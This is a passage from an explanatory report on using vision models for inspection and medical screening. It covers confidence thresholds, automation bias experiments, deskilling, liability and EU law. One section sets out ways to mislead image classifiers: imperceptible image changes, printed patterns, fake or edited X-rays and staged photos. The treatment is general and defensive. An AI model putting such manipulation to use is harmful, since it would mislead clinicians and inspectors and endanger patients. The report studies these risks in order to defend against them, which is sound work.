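One defence is to have a person check the images the model can't judge. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a steel-defect classifier that sends an image to a person whenever its confidence is below 90%. Detectors trained only on defect-free products can also reveal a change in conditions, because their scores rise for every image at once. Baitieva and colleagues conclude that most of the detectors they tested could be used to detect such changes.

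A model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy if it is confident when wrong. The classifiers that Pedersen and colleagues trained on MedCLIP were often overconfident. Checking confidence also fails to catch errors caused by shortcuts, such as relying on a drain in an X-ray, because these images are not unusual for a model trained on thousands of them.

SuperADD often fails to flag objects with something missing, such as a broken wall plug or an empty vial. It looks for patches that resemble nothing in its stored images, and an empty vial may contain no such patch. The inspection machine in Lyon also failed to recognise empty vials, although it used a different method.

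A system that rejects unfamiliar images will also reject harmless ones. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that new backgrounds alone lowered detectors' scores by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. It proposes finding the product first and ignoring the rest of the picture. This helps when the conveyor belt changes but would hide a piece of glass beside the vial.

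The site also needs people to judge the rejected images. If the system rejects 2% of 10,000 vials a day, someone has to inspect 200, which takes about half an hour at ten seconds each. If a lamp fails and the system correctly rejects every image, inspecting all 10,000 by eye would take about 28 hours. Few factories would keep enough inspectors in reserve to do this, so most would have to stop the line until someone replaced the lamp.

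Local testing can catch some of these problems before deployment. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* found that a commercial model with a fixed threshold performed differently between hospitals, and recommends that each hospital test the model locally and keep monitoring it. The London breast screening services had to reset a model's threshold after about two weeks for a similar reason.

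### Deliberate manipulation

Someone who alters images on purpose can choose the change the model handles worst, so average results on dirty lenses and dim lamps are a poor guide to how well it will resist deliberate manipulation. The access an attacker needs depends on the method.

| Manipulation | Access needed | Who is likely to be misled |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny changes to the digital image | The image file, before the model receives it | The model, since people can't see the change |
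| A printed pattern | The scene in front of the camera | The model, though a person may notice the pattern |
| A false medical image | The hospital's network, or a chance to submit the image | The model and people |
| An old or staged photo | Permission to submit photos | The model and people |

Researchers have shown that tiny changes to an image and printed patterns can make image classifiers give wrong answers. A human checker is a strong defence against these methods because they exploit weaknesses that people don't share. In the two-checker formula, the correlation between the person's misses and the model's should therefore be low. The defence works only if the person looks at the scene or the image and does not just approve the model's answer.

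Fake medical images are harder to defend against because they mislead radiologists too. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports a study in which 17 radiologists assessed X-rays, some of them made by GPT-4o or another image generator. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed that some images were fake before they were told. Once they knew, they could tell real images from fake ones about 75% of the time. Experience made no difference, although specialists in bones and joints did better.

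In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists recognised only 19% of the synthetic brain scans as synthetic and were no better than chance overall. They tended to call everything real, which is sensible in a hospital where nearly every image is real.

Adding a disease to a patient's real X-ray could be more dangerous than inventing a whole image, because the rest of the X-ray still matches the patient. In the study by Cooke and colleagues, radiologists saw the added disease in 89% to 99% of the edited images for six conditions. They were asked to assess the images, not to detect fraud, so the study does not show how often they would have become suspicious. It also tested only added diseases, although the same kind of software can remove findings. Removing a tumour would be worse for the patient,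 because the radiologist would miss it.

### Who would have a motive

Radiology Business' *Both radiologists and AI struggle to identify 'deepfake' X-rays* says hackers could insert false images into a hospital's records to change diagnoses or cause chaos. The Medical Republic's *AI-generated x-rays now fool radiologists* suggests that fake X-rays could be used for insurance fraud or by a patient who wants to appear ill. The fraudster and the patient don't need access to the hospital's network because they can submit the image themselves.

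In most of the other procedures, the people whose work the model checks have the clearest motive to deceive it. A contractor may get paid only after a photo shows that the job is complete, and an American railway can lose its reduced inspection schedule if its machines find too many defects. They rarely need a sophisticated attack. A contractor can send last week's photo or point the camera away from the fault. The railway waiver already forbids one such trick, imposing a temporary speed restriction before a machine run.

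A site should first control who can take the photos, move the camera or change the threshold. The camera or scanner can also attach a digital signature to each image at capture, which lets software detect any later change, but this does not help if the scene itself was staged.

Software that looks for fake images will miss some of them. The Medical Republic reports that GPT-4o detected 85% of the fake X-rays it had made itself, and a smaller share of those from another generator. Fake images are probably rare in hospitals, so most of the software's warnings could be false alarms, as with the camera that looks for vial swaps.

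### A second sensor of another kind

A second camera beside the first would be affected by the same glare and the same printed pattern. A check that doesn't rely on light is less likely to fail at the same time. For example, aircraft inspectors slide a rag along a cable, and it catches on a broken strand whatever the lighting. High-voltage leak detectors for vials and radio tags for surgical sponges are other examples.

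*Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* cites systematic reviews in which ultrasound detected more collapsed lungs than X-rays of critically ill patients lying on their backs. But ultrasound depends on the operator's skill and works less well in patients with some lung conditions or air trapped under the skin. The reviews compare one method with the other, so they don't show how many collapsed lungs both methods would miss.

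The second sensor also has to detect the defect in question. A leak detector won't find a glass particle in a sealed vial, and a radio tag can't reveal a missing needle. If both sensors send their results through the same network, someone who breaks into it may be able to change both. The site also has to decide what to do when the sensors disagree. If staff trust the camera by habit and dismiss the other sensor's warnings, the second sensor adds little. Similarly, arbitrators in London dismissed most of the additional cancers that the model had flagged.

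## How people check when a model checks beside them

Most procedures that adopt a vision model still have a person checking. In Stockholm, a radiologist reads mammograms alongside the model, and in the Chinese mine, reviewers confirm each violation the model reports. The earlier calculations for two checkers assumed this person misses the same share of defects as before, but people may check differently when a model is also checking. They may accept its judgement when their own would have been better, which is called automation bias. They may also distrust the model and dismiss correct findings, or slowly lose the ability to find defects without it.

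### Experiments with wrong advice

To measure automation bias, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong without telling them when. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

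Two later experiments also compared people with different amounts of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan with and without a commercial model, which had raised false alarms on half of the scans. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an estimated cancer risk that was either right or deliberately wrong.

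| Experiment and measure | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct rating, with right and then wrong advice | 79.7%, 19.8% | 81.3%, 24.8% | 82.3%, 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues: harmless spot rated as certainly no aneurysm, without the model and then with its false alarm | 63%, 23% | 60%, 47% | 63%, 63% |
| Atman and colleagues: correct plan for the patient, with right and then wrong advice | 77.3%, 45.3% | – | 90.7%, 89.3% |

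Wrong advice did the most harm to inexperienced people in all three experiments, and *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable. It is less clear how well experience protects people. The most experienced radiologists lost 37 percentage points in the 2023 experiment and almost nothing in the other two, but Kim and colleagues had only three readers in each group, and the trainees in Atman and colleagues' study never looked at an image. The first and third rows also compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of each drop comes from losing the right advice.

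Some of the trainees' mistakes were dangerous. When the estimate wrongly suggested that a cancer was low risk, early-stage trainees chose the correct plan in 12 of 25 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when it was right. They also had trouble recognising when the estimate was wrong. Their median confidence in it fell only from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale in those cases, while advanced trainees' fell from 5 to 1.

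Inexperienced staff also gain the most from correct advice, so keeping models away from them would not be a good solution. The least experienced readers of brain scans found 69% of aneurysms working alone and all of them with the model. Experienced doctors can gain too. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a model greatly improved emergency specialists' detection of subtle collapsed lungs.

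The brain-scan experiment tested false alarms, which, unlike misses, give the reader something to look at again. Many readers told Kim and colleagues that they trusted the software to be highly sensitive, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might miss. Readers were also faster with the model, averaging 136 seconds per scan instead of 179. Faster reading is a benefit if the model has found everything, but it leaves less time to find anything the model missed.

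### How following the model raises the correlation

A person who follows the model makes the same misses as the model, which raises *r* in the two-checker formula. Suppose the model misses a share *b* of defects, and a person working alone misses a share *a*, independently of the model. If the person adopts the model's answer for a share *f* of items and judges the rest alone, then:

P(both miss) = b × (f + (1−f) × a)

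The table uses a person who misses 20% alone and a model that misses 10%. The figures are illustrative.

| Share of items on which the person follows the model | Person's own misses | r | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | 2% |
| A quarter | 17.5% | 0.20 | 4% |
| Half | 15% | 0.42 | 6% |
| All | 10% | 1 | 10% |

A person's accuracy improves as they follow the model more, because the model is more accurate than they are. But the person and the model together miss up to five times as many defects. A manager who tracked only each person's accuracy would think the arrangement was working well.

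People and a model may miss the same items because those items are hard for both, so shared misses do not prove that people are following the model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) separates the two causes by having pathologists judge the same cases with and without a model. The model's displayed diagnosis was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings done with its help, and pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those. But in 81 of the 93, they had also been wrong without the model, and in the other 12 they had changed from right to wrong.

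Most of the overlap therefore came from difficult cases. But the model can only mislead pathologists on cases they would otherwise get right, and at most 39 of the 120 were such cases. Pathologists switched to the wrong answer in 12 of these, or at least 31%. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same slide. The overall harm was small because the model was rarely wrong, and 477 readings changed from wrong to right with its help.

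### A radiologist or a model as first reader

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists in Strasbourg each acted as second reader of mammograms from the same 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw marks made by either a model or one of five other radiologists. For each reading, the researchers chose at random which source to use and whether to tell the second reader. The second reader could keep, remove or add marks, and this decision was final, without arbitration.

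| | Radiologist first | Model first |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensitivity | 90.7% | 85.2% |
| Final specificity | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| Estimated recalls per 1,000 women in ordinary screening | 168 | 208 |

The researchers had set the model's threshold to match the average sensitivity of the human first readers. The detailed counts suggest that final sensitivity was lower because second readers removed the model's correct marks, rather than because they copied its misses. Second readers missed cancer in 45 of 368 readings of breasts that had it. In 32 of these, the first reader had missed it too. In the other 13, the first reader was the model, which had correctly flagged the cancer, and the second reader removed the mark.

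Judging by the sensitivities, about 27 of the 45 misses occurred when the model read first and 18 when a radiologist did. Without the 13 dismissals, the model-first readings would have had about 14 misses and a final sensitivity of about 92%. The second readers' main mistake was therefore trusting the model too little, as the arbitrators did in London.

The second readers had reason to be sceptical of the model. Working alone, it had a specificity of 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers, and the second readers had seen a summary of its performance. They removed 193 of the 394 false alarms that the human and model first readers had raised. After allowing for whether the first reader was right, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first opinion came from the model, mainly because the second readers were good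 at removing its false alarms. If a flag from either reader had been enough for a recall, the pairs would have missed 32 cancers instead of 45, but they would have flagged 449 of 1,392 healthy breasts instead of 256.

With so many cancers in the sample, readers were probably more alert than in ordinary screening, where they might follow a model's "normal" result more often. They also had no earlier mammograms for comparison. The experiment is better evidence of how people treat a model with many false alarms than of how many cancers a screening programme would miss.

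### Detection after people get used to a model

Loss of skill matters most in procedures that rely on people when the model fails. An American railway, for example, may have to double its human patrols within a week. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using a model in late 2021. The model marked possible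 growths on the screen, but the centres used it only on days they had chosen at random for a separate trial.

The researchers compared examinations done without the model in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This six-percentage-point drop (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

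This was an observational study, and other things changed besides the use of the model. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with the model. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload could explain the fall in detection, and doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The detection rate also fell most at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7%, as would be expected if that earlier figure had been partly luck.

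Detection with the model on was 25.3%, lower than before the model was introduced, although the same product had raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial. The doctors may have become less careful on all days, but it seems at least as likely that something else, such as a change in workload or patients, lowered detection with and without the model. The average number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, did not change.

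Doctors' habits could still change within three months. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when a model was marking growths, and another in which people found fewer cancers on mammograms when they expected a model's help. In a letter about the Budzyń paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may instead have shifted their attention to other parts of the task, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as "hypothesis-generating".

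Later results have mostly not shown a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a model. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With the model | After its removal |
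|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection changed significantly between the first and last periods, though for the experienced doctors the uncertainty range still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Polish doctors were still using the model on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any temporary habit could have faded. The Norwegian trial's measure also excluded growths smaller than 5 mm, and any loss among the Polish doctors may have been in detecting those.

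*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison. A Japanese hospital put a model in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) points out that, in the same data, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the model and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Henry and East suggest that the model draws doctors' attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers answer that these cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, too large for the model to make much difference, so the groups of patients probably differed.

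A model may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with a model performed better in later examinations. But the study followed only six doctors, so individual differences between them may explain the result.

### Having the person judge first

The simplest way to keep a person's judgement independent is to show them the model's answer only after they have recorded their own. The Aberdeen screening service did this in live work, showing readers the model's flags only after they had decided not to recall a woman. If each of the two or three readers spent 30 seconds on a review, the 1,345 extra reviews would have taken them a total of 22 to 34 hours over seven months.

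The larger drawback of judging first is the lost time. The readers of brain scans saved 43 seconds per scan by looking at the model's marks first, and a person who has to search the whole image beforehand gives up most of that saving. Aberdeen did not compare this order with the reverse, so its results show that judging first is practical, but not how much automation bias it prevents. Judging first also lets the site calculate *r* from its own records, if the software stores the person's first answer, once the site knows which items had defects.

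### Hiding the model's result

In the Stockholm trial, the initial readers never saw the model's result. This keeps the model from influencing their first judgement, but more examinations then go to discussion, which takes time, and people can still discount the model there.

Hiding the first opinion also helps when both readers are people. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, a British study, found that two readers agreed more often when the first was more experienced, a sign that the second was not judging independently. But it found no harm to the service's results, perhaps because deferring to a more experienced colleague is often sensible.

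Showing second readers an opinion but hiding its source is a poor compromise. In Strasbourg, second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of examinations when they knew whether a person or the model had read first, and in 13.6% when they did not. Telling them takes no extra reading time. However, it did not solve the problem of dismissed cancers, as seven of the 13 dismissals happened when readers knew the source.

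### Adding known test items

Evans and colleagues showed that a hospital can slip known cancers into radiologists' ordinary work without the radiologists noticing. They did this to measure misses, and did not test whether it makes people more careful. To detect automation bias, a site would need items the model gets wrong. Suppose readers miss 20% of a set of cancers when they see no model result, and 40% when the screen shows that the model labeled the image normal. With 50 cancers in each condition, they would miss about 10 without the model's result and 20 with it, a difference just large enough to distinguish from chance.

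Reading 100 test mammograms at about a minute each takes less than two hours, but staff also have to prepare them and keep them out of real patients' records. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that a higher share of cancers may shift radiologists' thresholds without their realising it, so staff have to add the test mammograms slowly.

### Regular practice without the model

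Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regularly switching the model off for a period, in real work or simulation, and keeping separate records of performance with and without it. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are beginning to adopt safeguards for unaided skill.

The colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence on whether regular practice without the model prevents a decline in detection. Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations without the model, so if the model did cause the fall in detection, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese hospital had a similar arrangement and saw no decline. Neither study compared doctors who had unaided practice with doctors who had none.

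Practising without the model during ordinary examinations adds little working time, but patients lose the model's help. In Norway, that help made no clear difference for experienced doctors, but inexperienced doctors found growths in about eight more patients per 100 after they got the model. Trainees could do more of their unaided practice in simulation, which takes staff time but does not put patients at risk.

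Separate records would take a long time to reveal a loss of skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a clinic needs about 800 unaided examinations before the change and 800 after it. Each Polish centre did about 200 in the three months before it started using the model, so it would need a year of records before the change and another year after it. The 19 doctors averaged only 34 unaided examinations each in the later three months, far too few to tell whether any one doctor had got worse.

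## Who answers for a missed defect

If an aircraft's control cable breaks, investigators can use the inspector's signature to identify whom to question. The employer can retrain the inspector who signed, and a court or licensing body can punish them. The inspector can also refuse to sign, so a manager who wants to fly a doubtful aircraft has to find someone else willing to vouch for it.

When a vision model misses a defect, engineers can run the stored image through the same version again, and a fixed classifier will give the same score. An inspector asked about one cable eight months later has probably forgotten it. Engineers can also retrain the model and correct every site at once. But a model cannot be fined or lose a licence, so any punishment has to fall on a person or a company.

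A vision model can only partly replace an inspector's ability to refuse to sign off. It can return "unclear" for a poor image, and a manager's impatience doesn't affect its score. But a manager with access to the settings can raise the threshold until a rejected cable passes. This weakens every later inspection, whereas an inspector who gives in to pressure passes one aircraft. A site can restore some protection by requiring a named person to sign for each change to the threshold or the model.

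### What logs and stored images add

A signature shows who checked, but not what they saw. A good log contains the image, the model's version and score, the threshold at the time, and any human checker's decisions before and after seeing the result. An investigator can then tell whether the model passed a visible crack, the camera failed to capture it, or the image never arrived, as happened with thousands of mammograms in Aberdeen.

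Stored images can also make a miss look worse than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors can see an abnormality once someone points it out, and then find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. A fairer test is to mix the image with normal ones and show them to several readers who don't know what happened. If most of them also miss the abnormality, the original miss is weak evidence of carelessness.

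Some hospitals permanently store a model's marks with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. A patient's lawyer could then show the jury the mark that a radiologist had dismissed.

### Following one missed cancer

Suppose a screening service has replaced one of its two readers with a model. The model and the remaining radiologist both clear a woman's mammogram, and 18 months later she learns that she has cancer. The table shows what might make each party responsible.

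| Party | Possible fault | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | The model scores this type of cancer too low, and the maker gave no warning | Test results by cancer type |
| Screening service | Staff did not recheck the threshold after a new mammography machine arrived | Equipment and threshold logs |
| Radiologist | A competent reader would have reported the cancer | The image, read afresh |
| Regulator | It allowed the change on evidence that left out such cancers | The approval file |

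Several of these can be true at once, but the evidence against the radiologist is the easiest to find. The patient's file contains the image and the radiologist's name, while the maker's test results may be confidential. Regulators are the hardest to sue because American law generally protects federal agencies from claims over policy judgements. An agency that approves a bad change is therefore more likely to answer to Congress than to the person harmed.

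A missed cancer may also be nobody's fault. The Google model in the NHS study missed 9% of the cancers that the original screening had caught, so a service that adopts such a model knows the model will miss some. If the law requires proof of fault, a woman whose cancer was missed may receive no compensation.

Replacing the second radiologist with a model can harm some women even if it finds more cancers overall. Women whose cancers only the second radiologist would have caught (eight in the Stockholm trial) have a grievance, while those whose cancers only the model caught (19) have no reason to sue. Lawsuits are therefore a misleading measure of whether the change was a good one.

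### Does the nearest person take the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator in her account absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its maker. Automation leaves the operator to watch for rare failures, with less practice and less information than before. After a failure, the operator's last action is easier to identify than a design decision made years earlier.

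A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits this account fairly well. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The NTSB found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The board also criticised Uber's safety management and Arizona's oversight. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Some blame was fair because Vasquez had neglected the one task left to the driver, but Uber's decisions had left so much depending on that task.

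The death at Vanderbilt from a mistaken injection of vecuronium is a weaker example. In 2022, a jury convicted the nurse, RaDonda Vaught, of criminally negligent homicide. Prosecutors did not charge the hospital, which settled with the family. Vaught said staff routinely had to override the drug cabinet's safeguards, which suggests a fault in the hospital's system. But she chose the vial and prepared the drug herself, so she had far more control than Elish's argument assumes.

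The NTSB attributed the Joplin derailment to the condition of the track and noted that the local inspector had too much work. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, early commenters blamed the pilots, but investigators found serious flaws in Boeing's flight-control software. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

These cases are too few, and too famous, to show how often operators take the blame. They suggest that a thorough investigation can shift blame from operators to those above them, and that an individual may be prosecuted while an organisation pays a settlement. In the screening example, whether it is fair to blame the radiologist depends on whether they had the time, information and authority to disagree with the model.

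### How mock jurors judged radiologists

A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how a model's result changes how much people blame a radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented lawsuits, one over a radiologist's failure to spot bleeding in a patient's brain and the other over a missed abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions, each with different information about AI. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

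| What the mock jurors were told | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The model also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The model also missed it, with the share of its normal results that are wrong | About 33% |
| The model found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The fifth version said that the model had found the bleed and also gave an error rate. Bernstein says that people who know AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

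The share of jurors siding with the patient rose by almost 20 percentage points when the model caught the bleed, but fell by only about six points when the model also missed it. The smaller change could easily be chance, with at most about 270 people in each group. So jurors did not clearly excuse the radiologist for making the same mistake as the model until they learned how often the model was wrong when it reported a normal result. The experiment can't fully test Elish's argument, because jurors judged only the radiologist and could not blame the model's maker or the hospital.

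The order of reading also affects how jurors assign blame. In a follow-up, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the model had flagged. According to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the model's flag. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The report describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist who read once, but the two percentages imply about 40%. Judging first helps keep the person's opinion independent and may also protect them in court, but it requires a second reading.

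Radiologists have a legal incentive to follow the model. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that they will avoid disagreeing with it because the disagreement will be used against them if they are wrong. In the London arbitration study, readers dismissed 93 cancers that the model had flagged, along with 2,307 of its false alarms. If fear of a lawsuit had made them accept every flag, they would have recalled about 25 healthy women for each additional cancer found.

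Experts may judge doctors in a similar way. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, rather than on juries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to judge an invented case in which a cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. The researchers varied whether an AI had recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor had followed its advice.

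In the clearest comparison, two doctors both gave a non-standard dose, one on the AI's advice and one against it. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, Americans rated the doctor who followed the AI 0.42 points higher, and German doctors rated that doctor about 0.76 points higher. German laypeople rated the two almost the same. The case concerned a treatment decision, so the result may not apply to a missed defect in an image.

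### European law in December 2026

The European Union is changing both who pays for a miss and what a maker must do to prevent one.

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for defective software | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists | From 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
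| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
| AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces product liability rules from 1985. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the maker liable for harm caused by a defect, even without proof of negligence. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, gives the start date. Products already on the market by then remain under the old rules unless the maker substantially modifies them.

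One miss does not prove that a model is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a screening model to find every cancer. But if a product's purpose is to prevent harm, courts must consider its failure to do so. If the maker withholds evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court must also presume a defect unless the maker proves otherwise. This helps a patient who has no access to the test results. The patient must still show that the miss caused harm, for example because earlier treatment would have worked better.

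Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Until it does, an Austrian patient can't use the directive directly against a private company.

The directive covers makers and other suppliers of products, so a hospital that sets a threshold badly answers mainly under national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove in such cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

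The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Makers will have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and override them. Organisations that use them will have to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties address Elish's concern by requiring employers to give the person who may be blamed some real control.

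Users will also have to keep logs for at least six months, unless other laws require longer. Six months is too short for breast screening, where an interval cancer may appear two or three years later. A service should keep the model's score and version for at least as long as it keeps the image.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties in July, partly because technical standards were missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) considers the Act too demanding and argues that the amendments mainly bought time.

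The same regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether a system is high-risk. The definition now excludes AI that serves only "non-safety related aspects" of quality control. It therefore leaves out a camera that checks whether a label is straight, but may still cover one that looks for cracks in a brake part. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, lists quality control as an exclusion without this qualification, so a factory that relied on it might wrongly conclude that its inspection cameras were exempt.

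A maker that has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new duties. A significant design change ends the exemption, which could discourage the maker from fixing a blind spot. But a maker that leaves a known defect in place risks having to pay for the harm under product liability law. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

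For machines, the main technical rules on AI will be in the Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the example of a vision system that detects people near a machine. If a safety component uses machine learning and can change its own behaviour, the regulation requires an outside body to assess it before sale. It is less clear whether this covers a model that stops learning before delivery. The Commission still has to write the detailed AI requirements, but the regulation's general safety requirements apply in the meantime.

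### American positions on autonomous medical AI

In the United States, liability for medical AI mostly follows state law on malpractice and defective products. Malpractice law traditionally places responsibility on the clinician, but if a model reads images alone, there may be no clinician who made the decision. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey of radiologists in which 41% expected radiologists to be legally responsible for harm involving AI and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

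The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses and carry insurance for them. At least one developer, Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability and carries malpractice insurance for its system's performance. The system, which the FDA authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation.

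A hospital can't assume that every maker will accept liability for what its product misses. If Mitchell Katz's hospitals in New York used a product to declare mammograms normal without a doctor's review, but the FDA had cleared it only as an aid to doctors, the maker could argue that the hospitals had ignored its instructions. The hospitals would then probably bear much of the liability.

A maker's liability also depends on how its product reached the market. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state lawsuits against makers of devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most imaging models go through lighter reviews, which generally do not give their makers this protection.

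### A written safety argument for train inspection

Courts usually assign responsibility after someone has been harmed. A written safety argument assigns some of it beforehand by setting out why a change is safe, what evidence supports that and who has accepted the argument.

The German railway company Deutsche Bahn is developing a vision model for a robot that photographs the underside of high-speed trains. Qualified staff currently do these inspections after a train has covered a set distance. The model learns what parts in good condition look like and gives a high score to anything unusual (Walter and Hegemann, 2024, *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance*).

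Experts first compile a hazard log, a list of everything that could go wrong. European railway rules then offer three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: follow an established code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk directly. Walter and Hegemann found no code of practice that covered the whole problem and no comparable system that had replaced human inspection, so they relied mainly on estimating the risk directly.

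For each group of AI hazards, the team draws a tree with a safety goal at the top. Branches divide the goal into narrower claims until each branch ends in something the supplier can demonstrate. The table shows one possible branch. The hazard and claim are illustrative, but the evidence follows requirements that Walter and Hegemann describe.

| Part of the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model passes a torn electrical connection |
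| Claim | In the stated conditions, it misses torn connections no more often than qualified inspectors do |
| Evidence on the data | Maintenance staff labelled the images, and the test images played no part in training |
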